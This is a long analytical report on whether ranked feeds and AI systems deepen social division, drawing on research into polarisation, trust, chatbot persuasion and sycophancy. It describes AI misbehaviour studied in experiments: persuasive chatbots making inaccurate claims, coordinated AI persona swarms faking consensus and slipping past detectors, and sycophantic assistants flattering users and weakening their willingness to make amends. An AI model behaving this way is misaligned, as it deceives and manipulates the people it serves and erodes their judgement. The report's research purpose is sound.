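| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| France | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Canada | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| New Zealand | 0.14 | −0.27 | 0.34 |
| Japan | −0.03 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| Australia | −0.05 | −0.47 | 0.05 |
| Britain | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Norway | −0.15 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
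| Sweden | −0.30 | −0.53 | 0.34 |
| Germany | −0.37 | −0.46 | −0.24 |

Polarisation fell in half the countries over the whole period, though the fall was statistically significant only in Sweden and Germany. Germans have had access to much the same platforms as Americans, yet their polarisation kept falling after 2000. This is strong evidence that these platforms do not polarise every society that adopts them.

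The last two columns fit the feed explanation better. In every country except Switzerland, the trend was higher after 2000 than before, as one would expect if a common cause began around then. But the change was statistically significant only in the United States and Sweden. Sweden, Japan and Switzerland also have only three surveys each after 2000. And 2000 is too early for ranked feeds. In 2005 only 8 per cent of American internet users were on a social network, according to figures cited in *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation*. Splitting the data at 2000 cannot show whether the change came in 2001 or 2012.

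A stable gap can also hide growing dislike. In *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025) separated liking for one's own party from dislike of the others, using surveys from 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. Their countries overlap with those in the table but also include Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain. On their 0–10 scale, a voter who rates her own party 8 and the others 4 puts her party 3 points above the neutral score of 5 and the others 1 point below it. If her ratings fall to 7 and 3, the gap is still 4 points, but her dislike of the other parties has doubled to 2 points.

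Similarly, people's ratings of other parties fell in nine of the twelve countries, and in ten the balance shifted from liking one's own party towards disliking the others. In Greece, Italy, Spain and the United States, dislike of other parties is now stronger than liking for one's own. Germany looks more worrying on this measure than in the table. Dislike of other parties probably matters more for this argument than the size of the gap, because a law on AI usually needs votes from more than one party. However, these trends cover about sixty years, and they don't show that feeds are the cause.

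Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that in live interviews for the American National Election Studies, the average rating of the opposite party fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. That is about 0.45 points a year until 2016 and 0.6 afterwards. Respondents rated "Democrats" and "Republicans" in the early surveys and the parties themselves in later ones. People tend to rate the parties lower, so the figures somewhat overstate the long-term fall. People who fill in the survey themselves also give ratings 6 to 8 points lower than people who talk to an interviewer, so the lack of in-person interviews in 2020 may have exaggerated the recent rise in the American gap.

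Any accumulated effect of generative AI would still be too small to detect. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so an effect of half a point a year would have added up to at most one point by the 2024 survey. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva's cross-country comparison ends in 2022.

### Trust in government and in other people

Most of the fall in Americans' trust in their government happened before the internet reached the public. In Bell's series, trust fell from 77 per cent in 1964 to 25 per cent in 1980, during the Vietnam War, Watergate and a period of economic trouble. It was 17 per cent in September 2025, so about 52 of the 60 points had been lost by 1980. Trust recovered several times after 1980, most recently after the September 11 attacks, but was 19 per cent in October 2015. A figure this low has little room to fall, so the flat decade since then does not rule out harm from feeds.

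The overall figure also combines opposite swings in the two parties. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, trust fell from 35 to 9 per cent among Democrats and rose from 11 to 26 per cent among Republicans. Answers to the question depend heavily on whether people's own party is in office. A May 2026 poll, reported in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans don't trust Trump*, put trust at 24 per cent, but it came from a different pollster and covered only voters, so it doesn't show a recovery.

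Trends in trust in other people are harder to interpret. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 46 per cent of Americans thought most people could be trusted in November 2025, the lowest of its six readings since 2018. But the figure had been 55 per cent only nine months earlier. The two readings from 2018 were 57 and 52 per cent, and the highest, 59 per cent, came in 2021, after years of heavy social media use. One low reading in a series this erratic does not establish a decline since ranked feeds appeared. *On the Country's 250th Anniversary, the American People Are in a Sour Mood* (Smith, Cooperman and Deane, 2026) reports that Americans have become less trusting of each other and of institutions over recent decades. Two-thirds of the people surveyed expect the country to be more politically divided by 2050, though the share who expect less division has risen by 12 points since 2023.

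### People and places with different internet access

*Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) found that polarisation grew more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39 between 1996 and 2016, both on an index of eight measures and on all but one of the individual measures. If feeds were the main cause, one would expect the opposite, because older Americans use them less. In a simple model based on age groups, the internet accounted for only a small share of the recent growth. *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome* found a similar pattern in voting. Trump, if anything, did better than earlier trends would suggest among the groups least active online.

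This is good evidence against a large direct effect on users, but like experiments on individual feeds, and for the same reason, it is much weaker evidence against an effect on society as a whole. Gentzkow points out in *Is Social Media to Blame* that social media could affect what television broadcasts, and that older people could pick up hostility from younger ones. A Cato Institute brief by the same researchers replies that these indirect effects would have to be quite large compared with the direct one for the internet to be the main cause. That is true, but nobody has measured the indirect effects.

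The spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for ordinary browsing and video, is a better test. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 to compare regions before and after coverage arrived. Since everyone in a region gets coverage at about the same time, the comparison includes some of the indirect effects that individual experiments miss. Over the decade, 3G reached an average of 39 per cent of a region's people, which reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from a mean of 51 per cent.

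Trust did not start to fall before coverage arrived, as it would have if coverage had come first to places where trust was already falling. The researchers got similar results when they used lightning, which damages equipment and slows network construction, to isolate differences in coverage unrelated to politics. Confidence in the local police, whose work people can see for themselves, did not change.

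These results are hard to describe simply as fragmentation, because the new networks made people more aware of real corruption, so at least part of the lost trust was justified. Confidence fell only in countries that did not censor the internet, and it rose in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland. But better information about governments can't fully explain why populist parties in Europe gained votes as 3G spread (4.6 percentage points for right-wing parties and 3.6 for left-wing ones) while other opposition parties gained nothing.

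The study also provides a little evidence against rapid accumulation, at least for trust in government and up to 2017. The effect of a given amount of 3G coverage stayed about the same throughout the decade. If it had grown strongly with years of use, it should have been larger in the later surveys, when more regions had had 3G for a long time. This pattern also suggests that the effect did not wear off as the technology became familiar.

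#### Democracies and authoritarian states

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 articles on digital media and politics and classed only 24 as causal evidence. Most linked digital media to more political participation and knowledge, but also to lower trust, more polarisation and more support for populists. The benefits appeared mostly in the emerging democracies of South America, Africa and South Asia, and the harms mostly in Europe and the United States. In authoritarian countries in Asia, access to an uncensored internet reduced trust in the political system. The reviewers leave it to readers to judge whether that is harmful, because losing faith in an oppressive government may be a step towards democracy.

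Censorship does not explain every difference. In a 2021 Chinese survey, people who did not use the internet trusted the political system more than those who did, according to *The impact of internet use in the digital era on public political trust in China*. This is only a correlation, and the two groups probably differ in age and education.

The large number of articles in the review makes it look more decisive than it is. It counts the direction of each finding but not its size, so an effect of 0.03 standard deviations counts as much as one ten times larger. "Digital media" covers everything from broadband access to a single platform. Researchers had registered only 13 of the 354 measured associations in advance. The reviewers also stopped searching in September 2021, before the null results from Meta's large election experiments appeared.

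### Rival explanations

*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2020), an early nine-country version of the comparison in the table above, favoured causes specific to the United States, such as partisan cable news, over more universal ones, such as the internet or inequality. This reasoning assumes that the internet has similar effects everywhere, but the 3G study shows that the same technology raised trust in some countries and lowered it in others. A ranked feed might likewise do more harm in a country with two hostile parties than in one with six that govern in coalitions. Still, each rival explanation leads to predictions that the feed explanation does not.

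The first rival explanation is **party sorting**, in which liberals move into one party and conservatives into the other, so that opponents disagree about nearly everything. If sorting is the cause, polarisation should start to rise when parties realign, as they did in the American South after the civil rights era, and it should rise even among people who never go online. The American rise before 2000 and the figures for older people both fit this explanation. Across the twelve countries, sorting and polarisation tended to increase together, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

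Cable news should have its largest effect on people who watch a lot of television, many of whom are old, so it would explain the age pattern much more easily than social media feeds do. Countries where private 24-hour news channels multiplied tended to become more polarised, though again the relationship was not statistically significant. If rising inequality were the cause, division should grow wherever incomes diverge, whether or not people use social media. Boxell and his co-authors found no such pattern, so inequality is the weakest of these explanations.

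**Elite conduct** has the strongest support. If politicians move apart first and voters follow, voters' hostility should track what parties do and fall when parties become more moderate, even if feeds stay the same. Good Authority adds that colder feelings may be a reasonable response to parties whose policies really do differ more. In the twelve countries, polarisation among politicians was the only factor with a statistically significant relationship to polarisation among voters (p = 0.011). But the researchers tested at least eight factors. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be roughly an 8 per cent chance of at least one result that strong. The relationship may also arise because politicians follow their voters.

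Feeds can also affect how elites behave. The Polish party made its posts more negative in response to Facebook's ranking change. Feeds can't have started the polarisation of American politicians, which began decades earlier, but they may have sped it up. Researchers could test this by comparing parties that relied heavily on Facebook before the 2018 change with parties that did not. If the first group became more hostile afterwards and their voters did too, part of what now looks like an effect of elite conduct would be an effect of ranking.

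## Persuasion by chatbots and automated accounts

A feed mostly arranges posts that other people have written, while a chatbot writes its own messages. It can therefore answer an objection, ask a voter what worries her and try a second argument if the first fails. Canvassers do this too, but only with one household at a time, whereas a single AI model can hold millions of conversations at once.

Persuasion can reduce division as well as increase it. A chatbot that persuades a conservative to support rent control brings his views closer to his left-wing neighbour's, but one that convinces him that his neighbour wants to ruin the country makes him more hostile to that neighbour. The experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure opinions about policies and candidates, so they are good evidence of how strongly AI can change people's opinions but weak evidence of whether it would divide them.

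### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots appear in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to shift their views in one direction, and then rated their agreement again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further in that direction than a control group did.

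Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. They shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than that basic instruction.

Model size mattered less than post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable chatbot. The researchers estimate that ten times more computing power would add 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. Training for persuasion made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the older of those two versions, so this ability is not limited to the largest companies.

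Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, even when the model had the person's initial opinion, the reasons for it and details such as age and party. In earlier experiments, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*) found no significant gain from messages that GPT-4 had tailored to their readers, and Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*) found no clear gain either. However, any chatbot adapts to what a person says during the conversation, and none of these experiments used an assistant that had built up years of information about a person.

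How much the conversation itself adds is less certain. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction, but their study was smaller and could easily have missed a difference as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, which was about 3 points.

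#### The trade-off with accuracy

Of more than 466,000 claims checked from these conversations, 81 per cent were rated accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and those initially opposed 26.5 points. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

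David Rand, a Cornell professor and a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. The results fit this explanation. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate, but it did not persuade more people. The false claims therefore seem to be a by-product of the quantity of information rather than the reason people change their minds.

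### Voters, debaters and canvassers

Lin and co-authors (*Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots during election campaigns, and Waldron (2026) reports the main figures in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University article. About two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris's policies moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that argued for Donald Trump's moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

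A change in warmth towards a candidate rarely changes a vote. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one in 25 American participants reported a different voting intention afterwards, compared with one in ten in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a chatbot had little effect on people who already supported its candidate. Those who moved most moved towards the other side's candidate, so this pattern doesn't suggest that chatbots polarise people.

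*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with increasingly skilled people. Participants discussed one of ten British policies for a median of 14 minutes, without knowing whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The skilled people included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

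| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

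Limiting the AI's replies was much more effective. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage therefore seems to come from the volume of information rather than unusual skill at argument.

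This also limits how far the result applies. Nobody can listen to 294 words in an instant, so the advantage may be smaller in speech. The software also prevented pasting, so a campaigner with a file of prepared answers might do better than these debaters. Everyone was talking to a stranger, whereas people often discuss politics with someone they know and trust.

The last experiment compared AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, though donating part of a £1 bonus is a much easier decision than a vote.

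### How long the effects last

Several of the researchers contacted their participants again:

| Persuader | Immediate effect | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots on American candidates (Lin and co-authors) | 2 to 3 points | 1 month | About a third |
| GPT-4o on British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | Not given here | 1 month | 36 to 42 per cent |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on immigration (Chen and colleagues) | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 5 weeks | 57 per cent |
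| Several models on British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders on British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 7.3 points | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |

GPT-4o's immediate effect on views about British policies was about 10 points, calculated from its 2.9-point (41 per cent) lead over a written message. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected donations from a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

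Nobody seems to have measured how fast the effect of feeds on people's feelings about the other side fades. The 2026 experiments on AI persuasion did estimate fading, though for policy opinions, and about 86 per cent of the AI's effect had gone by the follow-up. If effects always faded that much within a year, one conversation a year would never add up to more than about 1.2 times the effect of a single one.

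But the fading seems to slow down. In the 2025 experiments, the effect shrank by roughly 60 per cent in the first month. At that rate, practically nothing would remain after ten months, yet nearly 2 points did. That remainder may be a lasting change, in which case repeated conversations could add up. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and participants. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

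### Comparison with ordinary campaigning

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. According to Waldron, the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters was about four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots directly with videos and found them no more persuasive. The first experiment randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to chat with an AI, watch a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, or watch something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and the two effects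 were still about equal five weeks later. In a second experiment, real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a newer chatbot.

The chatbots' instructions probably explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues based theirs on door-to-door canvassing and emphasized rapport and compassion. Their chatbots wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, while the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments wrote about 300 words in every reply. The video was also a strong comparison, because Chen and colleagues chose it for its success in earlier research. Chatbots can therefore be more persuasive than ordinary campaign material, but they are not always.

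### Why paid experiments overstate the influence

A campaign has to get people's attention before it can persuade them. Participants in a study have agreed to chat and receive money for it, so the experiments skip this step. A simple formula includes it:

average shift among all voters = share who have the conversation × average effect on those people

Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves people 8 points, but only one voter in 200 talks to it long enough to be moved. The average shift across all voters is 0.04 points. A television ad that moves people 0.5 points but reaches 60 per cent of voters produces an average shift of 0.3 points, more than seven times as much.

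Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by conventional means. They add that campaigns can currently expand conventional methods much more easily, and conclude that chatbots do not yet have substantially greater potential to persuade voters on a large scale.

Opponents can use the same tools. If two parties' chatbots are equally persuasive and reach the same number of people, their effects on the average voter roughly cancel out. They may not cancel if one side has more money or a better model, or if the company that owns the best model refuses to let it argue for one side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in this last case, power would pass to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if everyone had equal access to it.

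Getting voters' attention is less of an obstacle when they seek out AI themselves. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reports on a survey by a foundation of American political consultants. One in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary, but only 1 per cent considered AI their most credible source. Groups on both the left and the right now study how AI models describe candidates. Everyday reliance on AI assistants may therefore come to matter more than campaigns' own chatbots.

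### AI personas that imitate agreement

People are influenced by what others seem to think, as well as by arguments. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns about groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to the responses they get. Such accounts could create what the paper calls "synthetic consensus", a false impression that many independent people agree.

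For example, a resident sees twelve accounts in a local group complain about a new bus lane and two defend it. If one operator runs ten of the complaining accounts, the other four are evenly split, and the resident has counted one operator as ten people. Schroeder and colleagues argue that this undermines the "wisdom of crowds", which depends on people judging independently.

They describe several ways this could fragment a society. Accounts could give each community a different version of events, making it harder for communities to agree. They could harass politicians and journalists until some withdraw from public life. Once people know that many accounts may be fake, they may stop trusting strangers online and retreat into private groups. Some operators might even want to be caught, since news of the deception would also spread distrust.

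The authors present these harms as conditional. Evidence from older operations, which relied on people and simple automation, suggests that reach is a major obstacle. They cite research finding that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI removes limits on cost and speed, but producing more posts doesn't guarantee more readers. However, researchers study the operations that were detected, and a successful one might remain hidden.

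#### The difficulty of detection

Detecting automated accounts usually relies on finding accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. AI personas can vary their wording and timing, which weakens that signal. Genuine protest movements also coordinate and post in bursts, so a detector that is too sensitive will wrongly flag real people.

Suppose 5 per cent of 100,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but also flags 5 per cent of the real accounts. It would flag 4,500 fake accounts and 4,750 real ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be real.

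Schroeder and colleagues aim to make operations more expensive and easier to expose, because they don't expect detection to stop every one. They propose continuous monitoring with public audits, better data access for researchers, and ways to verify that an account belongs to a person without revealing the person's identity. They warn that platforms may have little incentive to act, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They also warn that governments could misuse badly designed rules.

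### AI in the 2026 American midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 were a large, uncontrolled real-world trial of AI in campaigning. CNA's post-election review, *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 AI-generated ads with more than $187 million behind them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. The true total may be higher, because many states don't require campaigns to disclose AI. Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026), by researchers from the project, explains that they found the ads through media reports and students trained to spot them.

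More than 90 per cent of the spending on AI-generated political ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to Connecticut Public's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). In Michigan, an ad from the Republican Mike Rogers's side showed his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, hiding inside a Trojan horse, but El-Sayed won. The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle told Connecticut Public that many of these ads may have failed because they were absurd.

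The election results don't show whether the ads worked. Polls had predicted a Democratic victory, and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. The ads are also weak evidence about chatbots, since viewers couldn't argue with them. The election is better evidence against the simple prediction that a large volume of AI content would decide the outcome.

Foreign operations seem to have found few readers. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from their own circles, CNA reports. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger produced more than 150,000 posts on X, aimed at American, Israeli and French elections. OpenAI found an Iran-linked campaign that published about 100 articles under false names, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States rather than the midterms.

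Fake accounts were more visible in some local races. Cyabra, which sells social media monitoring, examined about 274,000 posts on six races and judged roughly one in nine to be probably inauthentic, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). In Georgia, bots wrote one in four replies to posts by two candidates for governor. But real users accounted for 99.8 per cent of views on X, and Cyabra found no evidence that the accounts had changed anyone's vote. Its estimates also depend on its own detection methods, and they do not measure AI activity alone because some of the accounts had human operators.

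Votes may be a poor measure of the effect on division. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, partly because the existence of fakes lets people dismiss real evidence. Such a loss of trust would be closer to social fragmentation than a few changed votes, but election results cannot show whether it happened.

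### Correcting false beliefs and finding agreement

The same ability can give people more common ground. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Science*, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then replied to that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still present two months later. Waldron describes a later study in which AI arguments reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not seem to depend on trust in machines. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to theories about events that are still developing.

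But the same method can promote belief in conspiracies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, conclude that people have no special resistance to an AI that misleads them. Debunking still produced more large changes in belief than promoting conspiracies did. It also improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting conspiracies had little effect on them. A later correction could undo the increase in conspiracy belief.

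Fewer false beliefs do not automatically mean less hostility, since people can agree on the facts and still dislike each other. Tessler and co-authors (*Science*, 2024) tested something closer to political agreement with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. The AI drafts several statements that the group might share, and predicts how each member would rank them.
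3. It presents the statement with the broadest predicted support.
4. Members criticise the statement, and the AI revises it.

British participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views tended to converge afterwards. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

The result is encouraging, but agreeing on a paragraph is easier than agreeing on a law that costs one side money. The participants also exchanged views only through the machine, so they may have agreed on a text without coming to trust each other much more. Whoever runs such a system chooses the question and could influence the wording, which would matter a great deal if governments used it to settle real disputes.

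### What decides the direction

Hostile political posts often did well in feeds because people reacted to them. Polite conversations full of facts were persuasive in the chatbot experiments, so a campaign doesn't need hostility to change minds with a chatbot. A chatbot trained to hold attention could produce different results, because the messages that keep people talking may not be informative.

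People are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relationship to whether people felt that their conversation partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The direction in which AI moves people's beliefs therefore depends heavily on the goal that a developer or campaign gives it, and on whether anyone requires it to be accurate.

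Such requirements can work. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. But a developer can enforce these limits only on models it controls. The small model that became as persuasive as GPT-4o was freely available, so someone who wanted to mislead people could run a similar one without them.

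## How AI assistants and companions affect judgement and personal ties

In most conversations with a chatbot, nobody has told it to persuade the user. Its answers may still change what people think when they ask for help with a cover letter, a rash or a quarrel with a sister. There are two opposite predictions about the effects. One is that ties between people will weaken if assistants tend to agree with whoever is asking, because both people in a quarrel will become more convinced that they are right. The other is that people will become more alike if hundreds of millions of them ask the same few models and get similar answers.

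AI assistants could reduce people's control over their own lives either by always agreeing with them or by steering them toward the same choices. A man whose assistant always takes his side stops hearing the objections that might have changed his mind. A woman who accepts an assistant's suggestions on everything from baby names to ballot measures is largely choosing the model's defaults, and a company that adjusts those defaults changes the choices of millions of people at once. Only the first effect is a form of social fragmentation, because people with uniform opinions would find it easier to act together, though perhaps on an idea that few of them had examined.

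### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can arise by accident from the usual way of training assistants, which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) outline in *Who's in Charge?*:

1. A company trains a model on a very large amount of text.
2. People compare or rate the model's answers.
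3. The company trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like.
4. It then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with the preference model.

If raters like agreement a little too much, the preference model learns to score agreeable answers slightly higher, and training the assistant to maximise that score can turn the slight bias into a habit. If raters chose the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 55 per cent of the time, an assistant that imitated them would flatter people at the same rate, but training for the highest score would favour the flattering answer every time. Raters also judge an answer soon after reading it, so their approval is a poor guide to whether they will be glad of the advice a month later.

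The bias is not inevitable, and companies now add other kinds of training, such as training on written principles. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The answers the preference model scored highest included about the same share of harmful ones as the full set, so it neither pushed Claude towards the problem nor corrected it.

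### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how sycophancy affects relationships in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time. The reported rate for the models was 48 per cent higher, which seems to mean percentage points, or a rate of about 87 per cent. These rates exclude replies that took no clear position, which made up most of a typical model's replies.

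The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time, which is close to what tossing a coin would give, so the result could reflect poor moral judgement as well as flattery. Comparing it with how often the models condemned posters whom the forum had cleared would help to separate the two. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

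The experiments with people are more informative. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 2,405 Americans to get either a sycophantic or a critical response to a conflict. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much the sycophantic response changed their answers on seven-point scales compared with the critical one, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

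| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

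Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of participants who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who got sycophantic ones. Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI affected these judgements. One possible reason for the effect is that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

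The main weakness of the live experiment is that no group talked to an even-handed chatbot. According to a preprint that reported two of the three experiments (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used two versions of GPT-4o, telling one to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the critical version persuading people to apologise. Some of those apologies may not have been owed, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. They left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured intentions straight after the conversation and then explained the manipulation to participants, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

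Participants rated the sycophantic responses 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and, in the live experiment, were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". A company that measures success by ratings or repeat visits would therefore have little commercial reason to make its model less sycophantic. Surveys that Cheng and colleagues cite found that nearly half of American adults under 30 had already asked an AI for relationship advice.

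These results concern sisters, flatmates and colleagues. They support the idea that AI can weaken ties between individuals, but they don't show that it makes supporters of one political party dislike supporters of another.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in ordinary use by analysing about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Software grouped and summarised the conversations so that no researcher read a user's messages. The researchers considered a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

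In the study, losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment, so someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars would not qualify. Krook takes a stricter view, arguing that people lose autonomy as they stop practising decisions. Because transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly lead to one of the three outcomes. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's belief in a plot against him creates severe potential for false beliefs, whether or not he acts on that belief.

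According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type.

Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent for society and culture and about 5 per cent for health. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up around 40 per cent of conversations. An overall average therefore greatly understates the risk in personal conversations.

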